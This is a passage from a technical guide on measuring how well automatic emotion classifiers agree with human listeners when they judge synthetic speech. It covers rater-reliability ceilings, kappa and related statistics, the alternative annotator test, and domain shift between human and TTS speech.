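Almost half of Test 2 is neutral speech. When clips sound similar, small differences between listeners account for more of the variation in ratings, so agreement falls. Agreement measured on dramatic recordings therefore doesn't apply to a TTS system whose clips all sound mildly cheerful.

In *EmoNet-Voice*, Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025) found much lower agreement among listeners using a finer list of 40 emotions. Six people with psychology degrees heard synthetic clips, each paired with one named emotion, and rated that emotion as absent, mildly present or intensely present. Cronbach's alpha, which estimates the reliability of the raters' combined scores, was 0.14. Schuhmann and colleagues attribute this to the subtlety of the categories rather than to poor annotation. Either way, a judge can't agree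 closely with ratings this inconsistent.

### The human ceiling

The limit on a judge's agreement can be derived from how consistent the listeners are. Suppose each clip has a true value *t*, the average rating that a very large panel would give it. Each listener's rating is *t* plus an independent error *e*. The reliability of a single rater, *r*, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between clips:

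*r* = var(*t*) / (var(*t*) + var(*e*))

It is also the correlation to expect between two listeners. Averaging *k* listeners divides the error variance by *k*, so the reliability of the average is:

*R* = var(*t*) / (var(*t*) + var(*e*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A perfect judge would return *t* for every clip. Its correlation with the listeners' average is var(*t*) divided by the product of the standard deviations of *t* and that average, which simplifies to √*R*, the human ceiling. With *r* = 0.3, the ceiling is √0.3 = 0.55 for a single listener. For five listeners, *R* = 1.5 / 2.2 = 0.68 and the ceiling is 0.83.

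| Single-rater reliability | 1 listener | 5 listeners | 10 listeners | 20 listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

If alpha approximates the reliability of a single rater, the ceiling on a judge's correlation with five listeners' valence ratings in the podcast corpus is about 0.94 on Test 3 but 0.77 on Test 2. A judge that correlates at 0.70 therefore has considerable room for improvement on Test 3 and little on Test 2.

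The formula also helps in planning how many listeners a test needs. *ParsVoice* (2025) reports a Persian TTS test with about seven listeners per clip. The average ratings had a reliability of 0.82 for naturalness and 0.59 for speaker similarity, so the ceilings are 0.90 and 0.77. These figures imply that a single listener's reliability was about 0.39 for naturalness and 0.17 for similarity. It would take about 22 listeners per clip to make the similarity ratings as reliable as the naturalness ratings.

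A judge can be inconsistent too. For example, an audio-language model can give the same clip different scores on different runs. The ceiling is then roughly √(*R* × *J*), where *J* is the judge's reliability. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses this formula for models that predict people's ratings of images. With five listeners at *r* = 0.3, the ceiling falls from 0.83 to 0.74 if the judge's reliability is 0.8.

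The same formula predicts how well one human rater should agree with a panel. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, analysed 140 recordings of spoken English, mostly by learners, each rated for fluency by about 80 people. A single rater's reliability was 0.371 and the average rating's was 0.979, so the formula predicts a correlation of √(0.371 × 0.979) = 0.60 between one rater and the average. The measured correlation was 0.62.

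Uehara's automatic scorer reached 0.82, well above the typical single rater but well below the ceiling of 0.99. This is not evidence that the scorer measures fluency better than people do collectively. Agreement between two people is too low a standard because both of their ratings contain errors. If two listeners' ratings correlate at 0.3, a perfect judge's ratings would correlate at 0.55 with either listener's. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) makes the same point about essay marking.

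In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026), two raters decided whether a speaker's words and voice conveyed different emotions. They agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.46 and with an automatic measure at 0.70 and 0.73. An accurate measure would be expected to agree with each rater at about √0.46, or 0.68, so these figures don't show that the measure outperforms people.

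The derivation assumes that listeners' errors are independent. If most listeners mistake a high-pitched voice for a friendly one, averaging more of them does not remove the mistake, and an automatic judge with the same bias will appear accurate. The derivation also treats every difference between listeners as error, even when two groups of people consistently hear a clip differently.

### One label or all the votes

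When listeners choose among categories, researchers usually reduce their votes to the most common label. Suppose 60% of people would hear a clip as angry and 40% as sad. The best single answer is "angry", which matches a randomly chosen listener 60% of the time and the majority vote of five listeners 68% of the time. A judge's ceiling on this clip is therefore eight points higher against the majority vote. For this reason, Inoshita (2026) keeps the two targets separate in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*.

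Inoshita also shows how uncertain such a ceiling is when there are few raters. In a collection of online comments with about 3.4 raters each, the estimated lowest possible error for seven emotion classes was 26% by one statistical method and 39% by another. The firmest conclusion was that at least about a third of one classifier's errors came from disagreement among raters that no model could resolve.

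An alternative to majority vote is to keep the whole distribution of votes, known as a soft label. If listeners split 60–40 between angry and sad, a judge that assigns probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 matches them much better than one that assigns 0.99 and 0.01, but majority vote counts both as correct. Soft labels need more listeners, however, because with only five votes the shares move in steps of 20 percentage points.

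*CoCoEmo* uses soft labels to evaluate mixed emotions. If two raters hear a recording as happy and one hears it as sad, the target is two-thirds happy and one-third sad. The researchers combined steering vectors in those proportions, then used emotion2vec to check whether the emotions in the synthetic clip ranked in the same order. They also counted how often the dominant emotion gained the most probability. One test set was 772 acted recordings in which the majority vote contradicted the dataset's own label.

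The table gives results for the TTS model CosyVoice2 on those recordings. The prompt describes the blend of emotions in words, and the steering results are for the stronger of two settings.

| Method | Target emotion probability | Rank correlation with votes | Dominant emotion gained most | Naturalness (listeners, 1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.200 | 0.111 | 69.4% | 4.11 |
| Steering | 0.149 | 0.209 | 72.4% | 3.96 |
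| Both | 0.335 | 0.319 | 76.0% | 3.00 |

The prompt produces a higher target emotion probability than steering, but steering follows the order of the votes more closely, so which method is better depends on the measure. All the rank correlations are low, and combining the methods lowered naturalness by more than a point.

Listeners voted on the emotions in the original recordings, not in the synthetic clips. Between 10 and 13 people rated the synthetic speech, but only for naturalness, so no listener confirmed that a clip sounded both happy and sad. The emotion votes are also ambiguous, because a two-to-one split can come from three people who each hear a mixture or from three who each hear a single emotion. Busso and colleagues let raters mark every emotion they heard in a clip as well as the main one, which helps to distinguish the two cases.

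### Leaving out the clips that listeners dispute

Many emotion studies remove the kind of disputed recordings that CoCoEmo sought out. In the podcast corpus, 48,180 of 267,905 clips (18%) have no winning emotion. *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) discards such clips, and *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (2025) notes that the test set of a 2025 competition excluded them. The competition's winning entry, MEDUSA, therefore achieved its 43% accuracy on clips whose raters had reached a decision.

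Removing disputed clips raises any competent judge's score because a single label can match fewer listeners on those clips than on the others. If five raters produce no winner, at most two of them chose the same label, so no label can match more than 40% of them. Suppose a judge matches a random listener on 65% of 820 clear clips and 30% of 180 disputed ones. The same judge scores 58.7% on all 1,000 clips and 65% after the disputed ones are removed.

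The judge scores higher when unclear clips are removed from its test set, but that score is a poor guide to how it will perform on generated speech, which still includes unclear clips. Removing the generated clips that listeners disagree on would be worse, because those are often the clips where the generator failed. A team can avoid both problems by reporting separate scores for agreed and disputed clips, with the number of each.

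Agreement among a few people is also weak evidence that a clip is clear. If listeners overall would split 60–40 between two emotions, three chosen at random will still all agree 28% of the time.

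## Measuring agreement between judge and listeners

The right statistic for measuring how well the judge's answers match the listeners' depends on whether those answers are categories, ratings or rankings. Most statistics give odd results when nearly all the clips are of one kind.

### Agreement on categories

Percent agreement is the share of clips that the judge and the listeners label alike. It is easy to understand, but it is high for any two labellers who both favour a common label. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that such habits would produce by chance:

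κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the listeners assigned labels at random, each keeping their own mix of labels. For each label, the judge's share is multiplied by the listeners' share, and pₑ is the sum of these products.

The invented figures below are for 100 clips that a judge and a majority vote of listeners each label "angry" or "neutral".

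| | Balanced clips | Mostly neutral clips | Mostly neutral clips, judge always answers "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both angry | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| Both neutral | 40 | 78 | 88 |
| Only the judge: angry | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Only the listeners: angry | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

On the balanced clips, the judge and the listeners each label half the clips angry, so pₑ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. On the mostly neutral clips, each labels 12 clips angry, so pₑ = 0.12² + 0.88² = 0.789 and κ = 0.011 / 0.211 = 0.05. Percent agreement is 80% in both cases, but on the mostly neutral clips the judge detects only 2 of the 12 clips that listeners heard as angry.

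Kappa can also fall without the judge getting any worse. A judge that recognises 80% of angry clips and 80% of neutral ones has a kappa of 0.60 on a test set of 50 angry and 50 neutral clips, but 0.35 on one with 10 angry and 90 neutral clips. Kappas from test sets with different mixes of emotions are therefore not comparable.

Some researchers therefore switch to Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of items given one label, averaged over judge and listeners, so it becomes small when one label dominates. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) repeats a warning that AC1 cannot simply replace kappa, because it assumes a different model of chance. In the table, a judge that never detects anger has an AC1 of 0.86, higher than that of a judge that sometimes does.

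The gap between the two kinds of statistic can be wide in real data too. *ViDoRe V3* (2026), a test of systems that search documents, had people rate the relevance of pages after a model had removed most irrelevant ones. Agreement was 0.469 on Krippendorff's alpha and 0.760 on a version of AC1 for ordered ratings. A team that lets a classifier discard unclear clips before a listening test would probably create the same imbalance. Publishing the full table of counts is safest. If there is no room for it, a paper can give raw agreement beside the corrected figure, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does.

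Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to several listeners. A clip's agreement is the share of listener pairs that chose the same label. If three of five listeners choose "angry" and two choose "sad", four of the ten pairs agree (three on "angry" and one on "sad"), so the clip scores 0.4. The average score over clips replaces pₒ, and the sum of the squares of each label's share of all votes replaces pₑ. Every clip needs the same number of votes.

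Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two answers about the same clip, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between two answers drawn from the whole set. For categories, a pair counts as 0 if the answers match and 1 if they differ. For ratings, researchers often use the squared difference, so the difference between a 1 and a 5 counts sixteen times as much as the difference between a 4 and a 5. Alpha also works when some listeners skipped clips, which is common in online tests.

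Fleiss' kappa and alpha measure agreement across a group, so they poorly summarize how well one member agrees with the rest. If a team adds the judge to five listeners and reports a single kappa for all six, ten of the fifteen pairs are between listeners, so strong agreement among the listeners can mask a bad judge.

### Agreement on ratings and rankings

Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers, such as a judge's probabilities of anger and listeners' ratings of it, follow a straight line:

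r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation of the ranks. If *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks and there are no ties among *n* items, it simplifies to:

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Neither correlation is affected by a constant offset between judge and listeners. If a judge gives 2, 3 and 4 to clips that listeners rate 3, 4 and 5, both correlations are a perfect 1. James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, that emotion researchers often use the concordance correlation coefficient instead, which also penalises differences in average and spread. In this example it is 0.57.

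| Statistic | Suits | Effect of an unbalanced mix of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories | Rises, because both sides often give the common label |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories, two labellers | Falls, even if the judge's error rates stay the same |
| Fleiss' kappa | Categories, equal numbers of votes per clip | Falls in the same way |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories or ratings, with gaps allowed | Falls in the same way |
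| Pearson's correlation | Ratings and probabilities | Depends on the few clips that differ from the rest |
| Spearman's correlation | Rankings, or ratings with uneven steps | Ties at the common rating leave little to rank |

Kappa also has conventional thresholds. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.6 as generally acceptable and 0.8 as strong. James notes that not all researchers accept such scales. One reason to be wary of them is that the invented judge's kappa was 0.60 or 0.35 depending on the clips.

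### An early test on synthetic speech

Steidl, Polzehl and colleagues (2012), in *Emotion Identification for Evaluation of Synthesized Emotional Speech*, tested whether an emotion classifier could replace listeners. They used the German collection EMO-DB, in which ten actors perform joy, boredom, sadness, disgust, fear, anger and neutral speech. They kept only recordings whose emotion at least 80% of earlier listeners had identified, so the emotions in the human speech were unusually clear.

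This was before speech encoders, so the judge used measurements engineers had designed. Software tracked 38 properties through each clip, including loudness, pitch, the shape of the spectrum and small irregularities in the voice, and recorded how fast each was changing. It summarised these with statistics such as the average, the spread and the position of the peak, giving 1,582 numbers per clip. A support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between classes, used these numbers to assign each clip one of seven labels.

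Steidl and colleagues trained the classifier on nine actors and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for every actor. They treated a synthetic voice as belonging to the actor it was modelled on, so the training data included neither the tested actor's voice nor its synthetic copy.

The study compared five synthesis systems and the original recordings. Two systems, tts and ttsE, generated everything from text. Two others, cgp and cgpE, copied the timing of each sound from a human recording and generated the pitch and spectrum. The E versions also received an emotion label, the "emotion flag", during training and synthesis. The fifth, resynth, took a human recording apart and rebuilt it. For each system, 15 native German speakers heard 35 clips, five per emotion, and picked one of the seven emotions for each clip, which gave 525 answers. Guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

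| System | Listeners, 35 clips | Judge, same 35 clips | Judge minus listeners, in points | Judge, all 466 clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tts | 15.6% | 14.2% | −1.4 | 14.1% |
| ttsE | 17.5% | 17.1% | −0.4 | 29.0% |
| cgp | 61.5% | 62.8% | +1.3 | 64.5% |
| cgpE | 61.0% | 74.2% | +13.2 | 71.5% |
| resynth | 79.8% | 85.7% | +5.9 | 81.8% |
| Original recordings | 87.7% | 82.8% | −4.9 | 83.7% |

Across the six rows, the Pearson correlation between the listeners' scores and the judge's scores on the same clips is 0.98. The two rankings differ only because cgp and cgpE swap places, as do resynth and the originals. These four items are each off by one rank, so Σd² = 4 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89. Steidl and colleagues concluded that the results "highly correlate" and that such a judge can assess improvements during development, if not make final judgments.

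### What a high correlation can hide

The six rows fall into three pairs: one near chance, one around 60% to 75%, and one above 79%. Almost any judge that can tell those levels apart will correlate highly with the listeners. A judge that scored both systems in the bottom pair 15%, both in the middle pair 60% and both in the top pair 85% couldn't distinguish the systems within any pair. Its Pearson correlation with the listeners would still be 0.996, higher than the real judge's. Without the two systems near chance, the real judge's correlations fall to 0.82 (Pearson) and 0.60 (Spearman).

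A developer is more likely to want to know whether adding the emotion flag to cgp helped. It made almost no difference to the listeners, who gave 323 correct answers out of 525 without the flag and 320 with it. The judge's score on the same clips rose by 11 points. That is only four more clips correct, 26 instead of 22, but the score also rose by 7 points on the full set of 466. Adding the flag to the text-only system also raised the judge's score on the full set, from 14.1% to 29.0%, while the listeners' score went from 15.6% to 17.5%, which was not a significant difference.

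Much of that second gain came from anger. The judge labelled 55 of 111 angry ttsE clips (50%) "angry", whereas only 11 of the listeners' 75 answers about angry clips (15%) were right. The judge scored more clips than the listeners heard, but the gap is large and resembles what Li and colleagues found years later with CosyVoice2 and emotion2vec. The flag may have moved the acoustic measurements toward those of angry recordings without making the speech sound angry.

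The listeners' result is also uncertain. Even if all 525 answers were independent, the difference between cgp and cgpE would have a margin of error of about six points either way, and 15 answers about the same clip are not independent. A real improvement of five points could therefore have gone undetected. The study provides no evidence that the judge was right about the flag, though it doesn't prove the judge wrong. This weakens the case for using the judge during development, when most comparisons are between close variants like these.

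The judge and the listeners can also have similar overall accuracy but make different mistakes. On cgp, the listeners scored 61.5% and the judge scored 64.5% on the full set. The listeners recognised 84% of bored clips and the judge recognised 59%. The judge also labelled nearly half the angry clips "joy", while about a quarter of the listeners' answers for those clips were "joy".

### Clip by clip or system by system

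Steidl and colleagues make all their comparisons at the system level, averaging the clips from each system and comparing the averages. An utterance-level comparison treats every clip as its own data point, and it can give a very different result for the same judge.

A judge that is nearly useless for picking out a good clip can still rank systems well, because averaging over many clips reduces the noise in the scores. If the quality of systems varies with a variance of 1, and the judge and the listeners each add independent noise with a variance of 4 to every clip, the correlation between their scores on single clips is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. With 100 clips per system, the noise variance of each average falls to 0.04, and the correlation between system averages is 1 / 1.04 = 0.96.

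Averaging only removes mistakes that vary from clip to clip. If the judge mislabels one system's angry speech because of a quirk in that system's synthetic voice, the mistake remains in the system's average however many clips there are. System-level comparisons also have few data points, since even a large study rarely covers more than a few dozen systems.

The level of agreement that matters depends on how the judge will be used. A judge that ranks finished systems needs system-level agreement, but one that filters training recordings or chooses among several versions of a sentence, as emotion2vec did in EmoSteer-TTS, needs utterance-level agreement, preferably calculated within each system. If clips from different systems are pooled, large differences between the systems can raise the correlation even if the judge can't rank any one system's clips.

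James recommends a confidence interval for every agreement figure. The usual method for utterance-level statistics is the bootstrap, which draws clips at random with replacement until the new set is as large as the original, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. When several clips share a sentence or a speaker, the bootstrap should draw them as a group, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

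The 2012 results would have looked less certain with confidence intervals. The judge classified 22 of 35 cgp clips correctly, which gives an interval of about 46% to 77% for the true rate. For cgpE it classified 26 of 35 correctly, which gives about 58% to 86%. With only six systems, a standard approximation gives an interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.99 for the Spearman correlation of 0.89.

### The listeners' agreement with each other

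A kappa of 0.4 between a judge and listeners is poor if two listeners reach 0.8 with each other, but good if they also reach only 0.4. The two figures are comparable only if they use the same clips, question and statistic, and measure agreement with the same people. Researchers can meet the last condition by scoring one listener against the rest of the panel, then scoring the judge against those same panel members.

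Listeners can agree little more than chance when they judge synthetic speech. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) calculated a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.01 for a public collection in which people chose the more natural of two synthetic clips, and 0.05 for SOMOS, a public collection of quality ratings. When listeners agree this little, the human ceiling is low unless many of them rate each clip.

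High agreement within a panel doesn't guarantee that its ratings are a useful target for a judge. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one language model's ratings of 1,600 text summaries with those of two panels. The model's ratings correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' ratings were not random, since one worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others. But their ratings varied with the article and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, so they didn't show which system was better. Some of the experts' consistency may come from a second round in which they saw each other's scores. A figure for agreement with humans therefore needs to specify which panel was used.

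A single correlation also combines clips that listeners agree on with clips they disagree on, which can hide where the machine's labels go wrong. *Beyond correlation* (2024) therefore splits the items by how uncertain the human labels are.

### The alternative annotator test

None of these statistics includes a rule for deciding when a judge is good enough, but Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed one in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They designed the test for language models, but it uses only labels, so it also works for a classifier. It needs at least three listeners and, in most cases, 50 to 100 clips.

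1. Set one listener aside. For each clip, calculate what share of the remaining listeners gave the same label as the judge, and what share gave the same label as the absent listener. (For ratings, use the typical distance from the remaining ratings.)
2. Give the judge a point if its share is at least as high as the absent listener's, and give the listener a point if the reverse is true. A tie gives both a point.
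3. Divide each side's points by the number of clips.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's result is significantly higher than the listener's result minus a margin, ε. The margin allows for the lower cost of the judge. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
5. Repeat this for every listener, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

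Suppose three listeners call a clip angry, one calls it sad and one calls it neutral, and the judge labels it angry. The judge scores higher than the listener who answered "sad", because it matches three of the other four listeners and that listener matches none. It ties with a listener who answered "angry", since each matches two of the other four.

The choice of margin can change the outcome of the test. Suppose that over 100 clips the judge and one listener tie on 70, the judge wins 12 and the listener wins 18. Ties count for both, so the judge scores 0.82 and the listener 0.88. A margin of 0.1 lowers the listener's score to 0.78, and the judge's lead is not significant (p = 0.23). A margin of 0.2 lowers it to 0.68, and the lead is significant (p = 0.006, before the correction). A judge that loses more clips than it wins can therefore still pass the test against an expert, because experts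 are expensive and the test allows a larger margin for them.

Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten collections of text and images. On nine of the collections, at least one model passed the test with some form of prompt. They also note that a judge can pass by always giving the most common label. On one set of summary ratings, 89% of the majority votes were a 5, so a judge that always answered "5" would pass by tying on nearly every item. A judge that always answers "neutral" could pass in the same way on mostly neutral speech. They suggest giving more weight to items whose majority label is rare.

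The test is also easier to pass when listeners answer carelessly, because the left-out listener then matches the others poorly and the judge doesn't need to match them well. Omar and colleagues, three of whom worked on the original test, simulated their own successor to it and found that even a judge that labels at random can pass when human agreement is below 0.1. They recommend running the successor only when agreement is at least 0.2, and agreement in both speech collections is far lower.

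The original test requires the same people to label many of the same items, which is rare in online listening tests. Omar and colleagues avoid this by drawing three human labels per item at random, replacing one with the judge's, and comparing Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if, allowing for sampling error, the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%.

Even with careful listeners and a balanced set, a pass means only that the judge is an acceptable substitute for one more listener, which is a lower standard than matching the average of a whole panel. The test also doesn't detect mistakes that the judge shares with the listeners. Because it pools the clips, it doesn't check whether the judge errs equally often on each system, as a comparison of two TTS systems requires. A judge could therefore pass and still favour cgpE over cgp.

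### Scores and preferences side by side

A more recent study compares variants that are much more similar to each other than most of the 2012 systems were. Zhou and colleagues built EmoShift by adding a small trainable activation-steering layer to the TTS model CosyVoice. They compared it with CosyVoice and with CosyVoice-SFT, a copy they fully retrained on emotional speech. Ten listeners rated 25 clips from each system, five per emotion, on scales of 1 to 5.

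| System | Classifier accuracy (emotion2vec) | Emotional expressiveness (listeners) | Quality and naturalness (listeners) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice | 69.7% | 3.67 ± 0.14 | 4.07 ± 0.10 |
| CosyVoice-SFT | 69.7% | 3.79 ± 0.14 | 3.93 ± 0.13 |
| EmoShift | 74.3% | 3.96 ± 0.12 | 4.14 ± 0.09 |

The classifier and the listeners both ranked EmoShift first for emotion, and its lead over plain CosyVoice is larger than the listeners' margins of error. Those margins are probably too narrow for a claim about listeners in general, since only ten people took part. In a separate test, listeners compared paired clips with and without the new layer, and for emotion they preferred the clip with the layer about 80% of the time, whether it was added to CosyVoice or CosyVoice-SFT. The classifier's gains were 4.6 and 3.2 points. A direct comparison can reveal a small but consistent improvement that barely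 changes an accuracy score.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the steering strength. They reported the classifier's accuracy at the normal strength and at three times that strength, and asked listeners which of two neighbouring strengths made the speech sound more emotional.

| Emotion | Classifier, normal strength | Classifier, triple strength | Listeners choosing the stronger setting |
|---|---|---|---|
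| Surprised | 73.9% | 81.6% | 68.4% |
| Sad | 65.5% | 72.3% | 61.2% |
| Angry | 88.1% | 87.1% | 64.5% |
| Neutral | 78.4% | 77.1% | 55.8% |
| Happy | 65.5% | 61.6% | 48.6% |

Ranking the five emotions by the change in the classifier's accuracy gives almost the same order as ranking them by the listeners' choices, with a Spearman correlation of 0.9. This is better evidence for the judge than a gap between a flat voice and a human recording would be, but the correlation rests on only five points, and each listener percentage on at most about 200 choices. Anger is the exception, because listeners usually heard the stronger setting as more intense, but accuracy was already 88% and did not rise. The label stays the same when a clip already classified as angry becomes angrier, so the probability the classifier assigns to the target emotion might have tracked the listeners better.

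Zhou and colleagues compared strength settings on the test set, and triple strength had the highest classifier accuracy, at 75.9%. That figure is somewhat inflated because the same classifier's scores were used to choose the setting. At triple strength, a speech recogniser's word error rate on the clips rose from 7.9% to 11.6%, and listeners did not rate overall quality.

The design supports the claims that EmoShift sounds more expressive than CosyVoice to these ten people and that emotion2vec ranks the two systems in the same order. It can't establish how well emotion2vec predicts listeners' judgments in general, because three systems are too few for a correlation and the listeners rated expressiveness without having to name the emotion. Zhou and colleagues published only averages, but they could have compared the classifier's labels with the listeners' ratings for each of the 75 clips without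 collecting more ratings.

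## When a judge trained on human speech hears synthetic speech

Emotion classifiers learn from recordings of people. When a team uses one to judge a text-to-speech (TTS) system, the classifier labels synthetic speech, and its labels may change for reasons unrelated to emotion. Researchers use the term "domain shift" for this difference between the training data and the data being labeled.

Moving a classifier between two collections of human speech is already a domain shift. *EmoTale* (2025) presents a collection of acted Danish speech and tests classifiers trained on one of four collections (two Danish, one German and one Urdu) on the others. Accuracy generally fell, except on the German collection, EMO-DB, where classifiers trained on Danish speech did better than on unfamiliar Danish speakers. One possible reason is that EMO-DB contains only recordings whose emotion more than 80% of listeners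 recognised.

Ge and colleagues measured the shift from human to synthetic speech and provided the most detailed evidence that emotion classifiers transfer badly, but their study doesn't establish how much of the low scores is due to the classifier.

### How the study worked

The clips came from four openly available systems. CosyVoice 2 and IndexTTS 2 are TTS systems that take the emotion from a reference recording or a written instruction. Kimi-Audio and GLM-4-Voice are speech-to-speech models, which take speech as input and reply aloud. Their first replies were not emotional enough, so Ge and colleagues prompted them to repeat the answer in a specified tone, such as a clearly angry one.

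Four annotators then listened to the synthetic clips and discarded those that did not clearly express the requested emotion. The judge, emotion2vec, labelled the rest. If the annotators were right, any label other than the requested emotion was the judge's mistake.

For the main comparison, Ge and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the base version of emotion2vec on human recordings from IEMOCAP, RAVDESS and TESS, a collection in which two women read short phrases that differ by one word. They fine-tuned another copy on synthetic speech. They made this speech by transcribing the human recordings with software, having the systems speak the transcripts with the requested emotions, and filtering the results. The table shows the accuracy of both copies.

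| Test speech | Emotions | Judge trained on human speech | Judge trained on synthetic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, IEMOCAP | 4 | 71.28% | 55.67% |
| Human, RAVDESS | 7 | 77.88% | 22.12% |
| Human, TESS | 7 | 99.64% | 15.00% |
| Synthetic, IEMOCAP text | 4 | 49.58% | 89.20% |
| Synthetic, TESS text | 7 | 15.31% | 91.84% |

On synthetic TESS speech, the judge trained on human speech did no better than chance, which is about 14% for seven emotions. Its accuracy varied widely by emotion. The percentages for each emotion correspond to 30 correct labels on 196 clips: 18 angry, 11 fearful and one surprised. The judge mislabelled all 112 happy, neutral, sad and disgusted clips, where guessing would have got about 16 right. The copy trained on synthetic speech was similarly uneven on human TESS recordings, recognising all 40 neutral clips but only two of the other 240.

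The IEMOCAP result looks milder, but a judge that always answered "neutral" would have scored 51%, because about half of those synthetic clips are neutral. Average recall over the four emotions, which corrects for this imbalance, fell from 72% on human speech to 53% on synthetic speech. Recall rose from 64% to 80% for happy clips but dropped from 76% to 25% for sad clips.

*I'm Fine, But My Voice Isn't* (2026) reports the same failure in the opposite direction, from synthetic to human speech, in a model that detects when a speaker's words and voice convey different feelings. Trained on TTS speech, the model reached a macro-F1 of 0.74 on more TTS speech, but between 0.34 and 0.51 on three collections of human speech, where guessing would give 0.33 or 0.50 depending on the collection. Some of that drop may have other causes, since one collection is in Chinese and software assigned the labels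 in the other two.

### How large the fall is

The drop from 99.64% to 15.31% is probably larger than a team using an off-the-shelf judge would see, because this judge had been fine-tuned on TESS. The collection has only two speakers, so the judge had probably been trained on the voices in the human test clips but not on those in the synthetic clips. In another of the study's experiments, emotion2vec scored 83.93% on human TESS recordings, which suggests that this version had not been fine-tuned on TESS. It scored about 50% on synthetic speech from the same transcripts, after filtering. The two sets of synthetic clips differ, but fine-tuning on human TESS speech may have made the judge worse at labelling synthetic speech.

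Commercial voices were also a problem. Ge and colleagues used two OpenAI models to generate clips from the text of TESS and CREMA-D, a collection in which 91 actors read 12 neutral sentences.

| Generator | CREMA-D text | TESS text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini TTS | 32.94% | 46.42% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 52.63% | 64.16% |

Annotators had already checked the clips from both generators, so the gap of about 20 points may come from the judge making more mistakes on one generator's clips rather than from better acting.

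The size of the drop in accuracy also depends on the judge. C2SER, an emotion recogniser built on a language model, fell from 78.64% on human IEMOCAP speech to 74.24% on the synthetic version, but rose from 47.50% to 54.59% on TESS. Ge and colleagues describe a significant gap for this model too, but their figures show a small drop on IEMOCAP and none on TESS. C2SER was far less accurate than emotion2vec on human TESS speech, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

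### Weak acting, scarce data and unfamiliar text

The most obvious alternative explanation is that the generators expressed the emotions poorly. Ge and colleagues found that most TTS models fail to convey distinct emotions to listeners, so they filtered the clips. After the filtering, the judge's confusion matrix still had no clear diagonal.

Gaps in the judge's training data appear to explain only some of its errors. Earlier research had found emotion2vec weak on disgust, fear and surprise because it had learned from few examples of them. For one TTS system, the judge's errors were mostly on those three emotions, apart from neutral. But on IndexTTS 2 and the two speech-to-speech models, accuracy dropped for almost every emotion, including happiness, anger and sadness, for which training data is plentiful.

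The text might also have been unfamiliar to the judge, because GPT-4o wrote the 3,028 sentences in the first round of clips. Ge and colleagues therefore repeated the test with transcripts of human TESS recordings, so that both kinds of speech had the same words. The judge still failed, so the wording can't explain the failure. The voice still might, because a synthetic clip can differ from the original in speaker, pace and recording quality as well as in being synthetic.

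### Which stage of synthesis causes the trouble

Many current TTS systems, including CosyVoice 2, produce speech in three stages:

1. A language model reads the text and predicts a sequence of speech tokens, which are codes from a fixed inventory that each stand for a short stretch of sound. At this stage the system settles much of the delivery, such as where to pause and which words to stretch.
2. A second network turns the tokens into a mel-spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment. CosyVoice 2 uses flow matching, which starts from random noise and moves it step by step toward a plausible spectrogram. A reference recording supplies the voice.
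3. A vocoder converts the spectrogram into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play.

To find out which stage confuses the judge, Ge and colleagues took human TESS recordings and replaced the stages one after another. A tokeniser can convert a recording into its true tokens, and software can calculate its true spectrogram, so the later stages can run on input from human speech.

| What the judge labelled | Stages that were synthetic | Accuracy |
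|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | None | 83.93% |
| Audio rebuilt from the true spectrogram | Vocoder | 82.43% |
| Audio rebuilt from the true tokens | Flow matching and vocoder | 84.07% |
| Speech generated from the transcript | All three | 34.57% |
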